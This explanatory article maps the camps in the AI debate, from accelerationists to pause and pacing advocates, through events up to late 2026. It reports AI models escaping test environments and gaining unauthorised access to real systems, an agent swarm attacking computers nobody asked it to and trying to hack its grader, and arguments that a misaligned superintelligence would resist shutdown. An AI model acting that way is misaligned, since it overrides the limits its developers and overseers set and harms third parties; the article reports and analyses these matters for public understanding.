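# Camps in the AI debate: how to classify those who want continued progress with managed social change

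## What are the camps in the AI debate, and how did they form?

The debate about artificial intelligence (AI) concerns how fast the technology should advance and what people should do about the harm it causes or might cause. Journalists, politicians and researchers often divide the participants into camps, based on what they believe about AI or what they want done about it. Camps have no membership lists, and people often reject the names others give them. Two familiar camps are accelerationists, who want AI developed faster and with few or no new rules, and pause advocates, who want the most advanced development halted for a time or until set conditions are met. Many people fit neither camp and want development to continue while public policy manages its social effects, a view that can be called the managed-progress position.

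People's beliefs about the dangers of AI don't always determine which policies they support. Two people may both expect AI to become dangerous but disagree about whether to stop building it, while someone who thinks the danger is imaginary may want strict regulation for other reasons. This makes the camps harder to define than one might expect from their names.

All sides use a few common terms. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, a level that no public model has reached. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Deployed harms are the damage done by AI systems already in use.

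AI safety is the research and advocacy community concerned mainly with severe harm from advanced AI, above all the possibility that people will lose control of it. AI ethics is the community concerned mainly with harms from AI in use, such as bias, surveillance and effects on labour. Both names are contested. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that a biased policing tool is a safety problem for the people it affects, and that the duty to protect future generations is an ethical question. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider defining AI safety as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. That definition would include most of AI ethics, but they find it in tension with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

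### Two communities with separate roots

The AI safety community began to form in the early 2000s. Its founding thinkers included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that superintelligence could turn out to be wonderful or catastrophic and that research on controlling it had to come first, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of the community, traces its ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and to longtermism, the view that people in the far future matter morally as much as people alive today. Members found one another through web forums and career advice, and ran forecasting projects and prize competitions. In 2022 the community received a large amount of money from the cryptocurrency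 billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, whose grant-making fund closed when his exchange went bankrupt.

Much of this happened outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that working outside academia freed researchers from its drawbacks but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths. A technical agenda followed in 2016 with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose first author, Dario Amodei, now runs the AI company Anthropic. The paper set out five problems, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its measure of success without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable oversight, the difficulty of supervising a system whose work people cannot easily check.

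AI ethics came out of different disciplines from AI safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to critical theory, applied ethics and science and technology studies, the field that examines how technology and society shape each other. The two communities also tend to diagnose failure differently. If a hiring system turns away qualified women, a safety researcher is likely to look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher is likely to look at the history of discrimination in the data and at the company that chose to use the system.

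*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formal emergence of AI ethics and AI safety as fields to the mid-2010s, when organisations were adopting AI. AI ethics researchers gained two academic conferences of their own in 2018, FAccT and AIES. Safety researchers have no equivalent peer-reviewed conference and publish much of their work as preprints and blog posts.

Researchers have since measured how little the safety and ethics fields mix. Roytburg and Miller mapped who wrote with whom across 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community, and about 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score how far each of 3,555 papers engaged with the other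 field, and classed 95.4% as disengaged. Only 32 papers rejected the other field outright, and ethics papers did so more than four times as often as safety papers.

Both results have limits. Roytburg and Miller sorted authors by keywords, and 51% of those with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scoring would also count a technical paper whose author had no reason to discuss discrimination. The results are good evidence that the communities work apart, but much weaker evidence that most of their members are hostile to each other.

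### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Open hostility is easier to find in the spring of 2023, after the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). FLI is a think tank, founded in 2014, that works on extreme risks from technology. It dated the letter 22 March, though critics say it was published on 28 March. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a pause if the companies would not quickly agree to a public and verifiable one. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

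The signatories also wanted policies that would outlast the pause, such as new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, and institutions to help society cope with economic and political disruption. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the businessman Elon Musk and the economist Daron Acemoglu.

The letter's first footnote cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots", to support the claim that AI poses profound risks. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied on 31 March, in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, that the letter directed attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds" and away from what companies were already doing. They listed the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a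 few hands. They also objected to language that makes AI sound like an agent, because responsibility lies with the people who build it. In their view, the people most affected, such as gig workers, migrants and artists, should have a say in the decisions.

Gebru and colleagues also raised an objection that applies to anyone who wants policy to manage AI's effects. The letter had talked about giving society a chance to adapt, but they rejected the premise that society's role is to adjust to whatever a few companies choose to build. They saw the course of AI development as the result of profit-driven decisions, which regulation could change.

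Gebru and colleagues' charge that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms is somewhat overstated. The letter raised propaganda and job losses, and they endorsed its proposal for watermarks to identify synthetic media. But it did not mention the workers who filter AI outputs or the artists whose work companies had used. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published the same day as the reply, called discrimination, damage to labour and environmental degradation "deeply concerning" and said the pause would not affect other AI research or existing products.

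Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the reply, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the request left unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". FLI answered that a limit could apply to the amount of computation used in training.

A factual disagreement lay behind the quarrel. Bristow and colleagues identify the probability of uncontrollable AI as one of the main differences between the communities. In their account, safety researchers generally expect such systems to become possible, while ethics researchers consider them very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Anyone who holds the second view will see money and attention spent on extinction risk as diverted from people who are suffering now.

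*On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) reviews two preliminary studies of whether that loss occurs. One found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially during the rest of 2023. The other, an experiment, found that people became more supportive of work on ethics problems after encountering safety concerns. Häggström signed the pause letter and sides with AI safety, but he calls this evidence inconclusive.

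A second public statement, a single sentence released on 30 May 2023, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of three leading AI companies among them: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

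The sentence contained no policy, which helps explain how so many different people could sign it. Besides the company heads, the signatories of the center's *Statement on AI Risk* include the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later co-wrote the study of the divide between safety and ethics. Their signatures are evidence of a shared concern about extinction but give almost no indication of whether they wanted a pause. Several of the most prominent signatories went on building frontier AI.

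Accelerationists became more visible in the same year. Their best-known text is the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. They thought the greater danger was that caution would delay the benefits of AI. Häggström observes that with this third camp, the debate was no longer a simple opposition, because any two camps can find common ground against the third. In a public debate in June 2023, for example, the accelerationist Yann LeCun and the AI ethicist Melanie Mitchell argued against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark that AI posed no existential risk.

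### The alarm of autumn 2026

By late 2026, AI systems were far more capable. METR, which tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models could complete tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours about half the time, up from about an hour in March 2025. The same month, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. He had found the proof with the company's AI model, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

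Some concrete examples of loss of control had also emerged. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Both companies paused some tests while adding safeguards.

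On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

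Coxon's warning fits poorly with sceptics' long-held suspicion that AI companies warn about their products to advertise how powerful they are. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, although he still held equity in OpenAI. He reported no particular act of wrongdoing and said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He was predicting, from inside experience, what competition would lead companies to do.

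Within days, the heads of the companies joined in. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Altman supported him. President Donald Trump responded on 14 September in posts quoted in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX", and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He added that only China was happy about the opposition to AI and data centres. Basu (2026) noted in *I am the Hoax Buster* that some of Trump's Silicon Valley allies were already saying the alarm was manufactured.

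Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections on 3 November and will control them from January 2027. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) that investors worried the result might slow data centre construction.

Trump's tone had softened by then. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, November 2026). If Trump vetoes an AI law, the new Congress will need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override him.

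## What do those who want faster AI development argue?

Accelerationists want AI to advance quickly because they expect it to do far more good than harm. In the United States, many of them also want one light national law that would override state laws. Most of their arguments go back to two texts from 2022 and 2023.

The earlier text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (July 2022), came out of an internet subculture. In May 2022 Beff Jezos, the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon, announced effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), as The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts. The movement's founders begin the *Notes* with thermodynamics, arguing that matter tends to organise itself in ways that capture more energy, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are all products of this tendency. They want to follow the "will of the universe" by helping civilisation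 grow and use more energy.

The physics doesn't support that conclusion, because a natural tendency can be bad for people. One reader illustrated this in a comment on the post, imagining a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because her body will feed other living things. But the founders' arguments for markets can still hold without the physics.

The better-known text is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. He names Beff Jezos first among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, and 404 Media noted that he had put "e/acc" in his Twitter handle. But he draws much more on economics than on physics. He calls techno-optimism a material philosophy rather than a political one. Meyer (2023) rejects that description in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political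 and utopian, despite his denials*. Andreessen's list of enemies includes socialism and central planning, and he says that a campaign to demoralise society has used names such as "existential risk" and "tech ethics".

### Growth

Andreessen claims that "everything good is downstream of growth". An economy can grow by adding people, using more natural resources or improving its technology. He thinks populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, which leaves technology as the only lasting source of growth. Better technology lets each worker produce more, which lowers prices and raises wages. He thinks AI matters most because it can help solve problems in every other field, so slowing it would slow improvements in almost everything people want.

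He also argues that the benefits spread widely, citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, while the rest goes to society. But that figure is for society as a whole, and a translator who loses her job may lose more income than she gains from cheaper goods.

Andreessen's answer is comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is worse at every task can gain by specialising and trading. He thinks this guarantees high employment whatever machines can do. The principle does imply that people would still have something to trade, but it doesn't guarantee any minimum pay. If a machine can do a job for a dollar an hour, an employer has little reason to pay a person much more. Andreessen points to 300 years in which technology raised wages. But the machines of that period left people plenty of work only they could do,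 so the record is weaker evidence about AI that could do nearly all intellectual work.

In the manifesto he sees no conflict between profits and "a social welfare system that protects the vulnerable", because markets generate the wealth that pays for it. But he rejects a universal basic income, which he thinks would turn people into "zoo animals". An accelerationist can therefore support some of the social policies that the managed-progress camp wants, while opposing rules on AI itself.

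Andreessen has made much the same case in 2026, now as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)*. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.) In that June conversation, Andreessen and Girishankar (2026) discussed how regulation, policy choices and a lack of infrastructure hold back progress. The introduction to a February a16z podcast supported this argument with history, putting productivity growth at three times today's rate in 1880 and twice today's rate in 1930, and blaming the later slowdown on regulation. By those figures, half of the decline happened before the regulations arrived.

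### The cost of delay

Andreessen also claims that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and other causes. If people stop the development of an AI that could have prevented deaths, he calls those deaths "a form of murder". His co-founder Ben Horowitz predicted in a 2026 a16z podcast that AI would end traffic deaths and cure cancer.

Meyer asked who actually wants to slow down medical AI. Even the 2023 pause proposal covered only the most powerful models. Accelerationists can reply that medical AI is hard to exempt, since scientists may use the same general-purpose models that a pause would hold back.

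A bigger difficulty is that Andreessen counts the people who might die because of a delay but not those it might save. Suppose that faster AI would save ten million lives a year, roughly a sixth of all deaths. With eight billion people alive, a one-year delay would be expected to save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by an eighth of a percentage point. Anyone who thinks a delay would reduce the risk by more than that should favour it on Andreessen's own standard of lives saved.

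To rescue the argument, an accelerationist has to show that the risk is tiny or that delay wouldn't reduce it. The second claim is more plausible than it might sound, because less careful developers could use the time to catch up. Whether to delay depends on how dangerous AI is and whether people can make good use of the extra time, not just on how many patients AI could save.

### Markets and regulators

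Andreessen borrows his case for markets from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that knowledge of what people need is scattered among them, so no central authority can collect it all, but that prices convey much of it. The founders of e/acc add that regulators rely on overly simple models of society. They would rather let many companies try different things and see which succeed, and worry that heavy regulation would suppress that variety.

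Nuclear power is Andreessen's best example. He thinks excessive caution prevented Western countries from building a large supply of clean energy, and calls this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. People who favour AI regulation need to take this kind of harm seriously, since it is easy to overlook people who suffer because a technology was never built.

Markets correct mistakes best when the people who suffer from a product can stop buying it. But someone who loses their savings to a scammer with a cloned voice may never have bought an AI product. Markets can also fail on a large scale, and Jones (2023) objected that Andreessen's account leaves out market crashes. Accelerationists can answer that courts could make companies pay for the damage, without a regulator approving each product in advance. This would work for many ordinary harms, but not for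 a disaster that cost more than the company was worth or left nobody to sue.

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), Andreessen also compares campaigners for AI regulation to two groups that supported alcohol prohibition. The "Baptists" sincerely believed that alcohol was destroying society, while the "bootleggers" wanted a ban because they sold illegal alcohol. He casts sincere AI safety advocates as the Baptists and company heads who want protection from competitors as the bootleggers. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and he writes that those banks are now much larger.

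This is a reasonable worry about how officials write laws, since a big company can afford legal and paperwork costs that would put a small one out of business. But lawmakers can exempt small companies. New York's RAISE Act, for example, requires only the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

Andreessen's critics can also make the same argument about his motives, because his firm stands to profit from weak rules. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* describes e/acc as a thin philosophical veneer on the industry's usual impulses. Political donations in 2026 complicate both accusations. OpenAI's president helped fund a campaign for light regulation, while Anthropic supported a group that wants stronger safeguards. Both companies are incumbents, so market position alone can't explain what each wants.

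Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, criticise Andreessen's manifesto for treating concerns about ethics and inequality as irrational or ideological. The criticism is fair for much of the text. Andreessen attributes his opponents' views to resentment and to ideas left over from communism, but they could still be right about a risk even if he is right about their motives.

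### Three reasons for wanting speed

Accelerationists want speed for different reasons. Some welcome superintelligence for its own sake. The founders of e/acc have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning they don't mind whether future intelligent beings are human. They expect intelligence to need non-biological forms to spread to the stars, and they compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the sun goes round the earth. Andreessen is just as enthusiastic about an "intelligence takeoff", but he insists that machines work for people and that people will remain in charge.

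The obvious objection to the founders' view is that it accepts humanity's replacement, while most people want humanity to survive. The founders reply that conscious intelligences would outcompete unconscious "zombie" ones, so whatever succeeds humanity would have experiences. They offer no evidence for this. A milder offshoot, "defensive" accelerationism, puts protective technologies first.

Other accelerationists mainly want the United States to stay ahead of China. They fear that an authoritarian government would use a lead in AI to control its people and export its methods. Andreessen told Fortune (2023) that officials in Washington began to want American AI companies to succeed once someone mentioned China. The a16z podcast from February 2026 argued that the world will run on either American or Chinese AI and will inherit the values built into it.

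This argument has a problem if AI is hard to control, because fear of losing gives each country a reason to cut corners, and neither would benefit from a system that escapes its control. Jacob Coxon warned about the same kind of pressure between companies when he left Anthropic. Defenders of the race answer that if the United States slowed down alone, it would give up its lead and its best means of persuading China to accept limits. That is a strong argument against slowing down alone, but a much weaker one against an agreement both countries could verify.

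Another group doubts that AI is dangerous. Its usual representative is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI and Meta's chief AI scientist for many years. LeCun argues that language models lack an understanding of the physical world and that human-level AI will need a different design, which engineers can make safe. He thinks governments should regulate products rather than research. Andreessen went further in *Why AI Will Save the World*, arguing that AI will no more come alive than a toaster will and asking what evidence could prove the safety advocates wrong.

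The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of that essay, noticed that Andreessen treats AI as only code when he discusses danger but calls it "infinitely compassionate" when he describes its benefits. A system can cause harm without being alive if it pursues a goal in ways that people didn't intend and can't stop. The models that broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026 are evidence that AI can get past the limits its developers set. A doubter can fairly reply that better security would have held them and that a breakout is a long way from extinction, but the toaster comparison is now hard to defend.

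Doubting that AI will cause extinction also doesn't commit someone to opposing rules. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors shared that doubt in their reply to the pause letter but still called for regulation. Someone who shares LeCun's view of the technology needs a further belief to support the accelerationist programme, such as that existing law can handle present harms.

### Selling chips to China

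These differences matter when the US government decides whether to let American companies sell advanced AI chips to China. Developers need huge numbers of chips to train frontier models, and the United States restricts sales of the best chips. Since 19 November 2026, it has also required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). Chinese developers had been using data centres abroad to get around the restrictions.

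Someone who holds to the founding principles of e/acc should oppose these controls, which are a clear case of top-down interference in a market and slow the growth of intelligence in a large part of the world. A person who doubts that AI is dangerous has no safety reason to support the controls either, but might still want to keep the chips from China's army or police.

Those who want to beat China disagree among themselves because they define winning differently. If winning means having the best models, withholding chips makes sense. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips abroad, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026).

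But winning can also mean having the most customers. Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, told a16z that American models had to be both the best in the world and the most widely used, since the country would become irrelevant if nobody used its excellent models. On this view, selling chips abroad could keep foreign developers dependent on American technology, while a ban would give Chinese chipmakers a market protected from American competition.

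The argument over export controls has continued for some time. In *Replay 2025*, Horowitz, Andreessen and colleagues (2026) talked with David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, about the controls and competition with China. Mallaby discussed the limits of the controls in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. A politician who calls himself an accelerationist could consistently vote for or against them.

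### Spending in the 2026 elections

Accelerationists' main political organisation is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million and wants a single set of light national rules (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Super PACs backed by OpenAI and a16z figures also set out to punish lawmakers who had pushed for state rules (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*).

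A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that none of the money went to elections. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money.

AI super PACs on all sides spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Sataua's tally includes these contests involving Leading the Future's committees:

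| Contest | Spending on the accelerationist side | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican), including money from a separate committee that supports data centres | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana 1st District | $590,428 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint conceded |
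| Florida 25th District | $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Moskowitz won |

The New York primary looks like the network's greatest success, since the loser, Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, more than the accelerationists spent to defeat him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters were hardly choosing between regulation and none.

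Leading the Future became more cautious after the primaries. Sledge found that, by late October, the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) counted AI and cryptocurrency committees together and found that most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates.

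These defeats mean less than they may seem to, because most Republicans backed by either AI network lost in the closest races, in a year when Democrats won both houses. Public First's Republican arm also lost in Florida, where it spent $857,426 on Moskowitz's opponent.

The votes on data centres, which house the computers that AI runs on, are better evidence of public resistance. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews made her opponent's support from the industry part of the campaign, calling her "Data Center Darline". By October even Altman, whose company's president was one of the largest donors, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

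## What separates a ban, a pause and a slower pace?

People who reject the accelerationist case often say that AI should "slow down", but they can mean at least five different things. A ban makes some kind of AI development illegal, with no plan to allow it again. A conditional prohibition makes it illegal until certain conditions hold, such as good evidence that it would be safe. A fixed-term pause ends on a set date, whether or not safety has improved. Pacing slows the growth of AI capabilities without halting it, so that safeguards can keep up. The fifth is a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones.

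Journalists sometimes confuse these demands. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to back international work on ways of pacing automated AI research. They thought society might need more time if AI began to improve faster than people could understand or control it, but that competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. They weren't asking anyone to slow down yet, as Stan explained in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). But CNN's report, which ABC11 ran as *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), described the letter as a plea to slow AI development. A signatory could be happy with the current speed and still want a way to reduce it later.

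Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. Some signatories wanted to go further than the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, added a comment that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it down.

### Bans and conditional prohibitions

The best-known case for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argued the case at length in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

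Yudkowsky and Soares start from how engineers make AI models. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model's behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training. A superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would have reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off, because both would help it achieve those goals. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers would get no second attempt, since nobody could correct a system that had already outwitted everyone.

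The choice between a ban, a pause and a slower pace depends largely on whether developers can learn enough from weaker models before building stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that methods that work on a model too weak to take over will fail on one strong enough to do so. Amodei thinks researchers can already learn a great deal from today's models about how to build later ones well. But a halt on training wouldn't prevent anyone from studying existing models, so a person could agree with Amodei and still want a halt.

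In November 2025, MIRI researchers turned the demand into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4. Inspectors would track AI chips to check that countries complied. Members would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, but people could keep using existing AI applications. The researchers admit that better training methods could make the limit less effective and that governments don't yet have the political will to sign.

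Even this isn't a permanent ban, because the coalition could allow development again once it no longer carried catastrophic risks. MIRI thinks reaching that point could take decades. The protest group Stop AI does want a permanent ban on superintelligence.

The clearest call for a conditional ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The public could therefore refuse superintelligence even if scientists thought it was safe. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

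Unlike MIRI's treaty, this prohibition would leave companies free to build better frontier AI as long as it fell short of superintelligence, so someone who wants AI progress to continue could support it. But the signatories didn't say who would judge whether scientists agreed, or how a developer could tell, before training a model, whether it would be superintelligent.

Altman has suggested a similar burden of proof for each training run. In November 2026 he told the UN Security Council that developers should put off training a model unless they could make an "extremely strong" case for human control, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control*.

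### Pauses

The 2023 pause letter is the usual example of a fixed-term pause, although its signatories asked for "at least" six months. An end date makes it easy to check whether a pause is over, and companies may accept a fixed-term pause more readily than an open-ended halt. But the pause can end before anyone has solved the problem that led to it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers couldn't have used the time well. The models of that year couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do both, so he thinks researchers could now learn much more from extra time. This argument would also support a pause in 2026, so he needs other reasons for rejecting one.

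Companies have since paused some work voluntarily. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. The following month, Altman told staff he was considering a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

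Anthropic has postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company will use the time to improve alignment and protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it gets better at detecting misuse. Both measures are voluntary, and the company can end them when it chooses.

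Some people want these companies to stop altogether, even if no rival follows, a position they call "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). The writer Scott Alexander argued against it in November 2026, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin replied in its defence. Häggström (2026) also supports it in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that, whatever competitors do. This principle is hard to dispute if stopping does delay the outcome. But if a less careful company took the lead, the delay might be short, and the world might lose a developer that had been trying to reduce the danger.

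### Pacing

In his September essay, Amodei says companies should take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators should confirm that they have. He says this pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

Two developments convinced Amodei that this was necessary. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because companies were using AI to build AI. And in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

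His plan has three parts, which governments and companies could pursue in any order:

- Frontier companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

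This left open what a company would have to stop doing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposed legislation that would partly settle this. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and the embedded evaluators would become compulsory. An agency could block the training or use of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. Each restriction would end when the model's safeguards caught up.

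Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls this close to a licence to train. It also brings pacing nearer to a conditional prohibition than its supporters usually admit, because the agency could hold back a company's next model for years if the company couldn't make it safe enough. The main difference from the October 2025 statement is that a conditional prohibition keeps development illegal until someone shows that the conditions hold, while Amodei's version of pacing keeps it legal unless an agency objects.

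Within hours of the September essay, the heads of several large companies supported pacing, including Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up an accelerationist argument for pacing by saying that slow AI is smooth and smooth AI is fast. An accelerationist who fears that a disaster would lead to much harsher rules might well agree.

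### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Someone could support the speed limit in Amodei's proposed law without supporting the rest of it. He points out that companies have used AI for years in minor research tasks, such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor without any human involvement or understanding, and the successor might do the same. He thinks this could soon be possible and that no company should do it.

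To prevent it, he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company develops a significantly more capable frontier model. During that time the company couldn't use the model to make future ones more capable. A qualified agency could make the period much longer. Each wait would give researchers time to examine a model before it influenced the next, and would slow the cycle in which better models produce better models.

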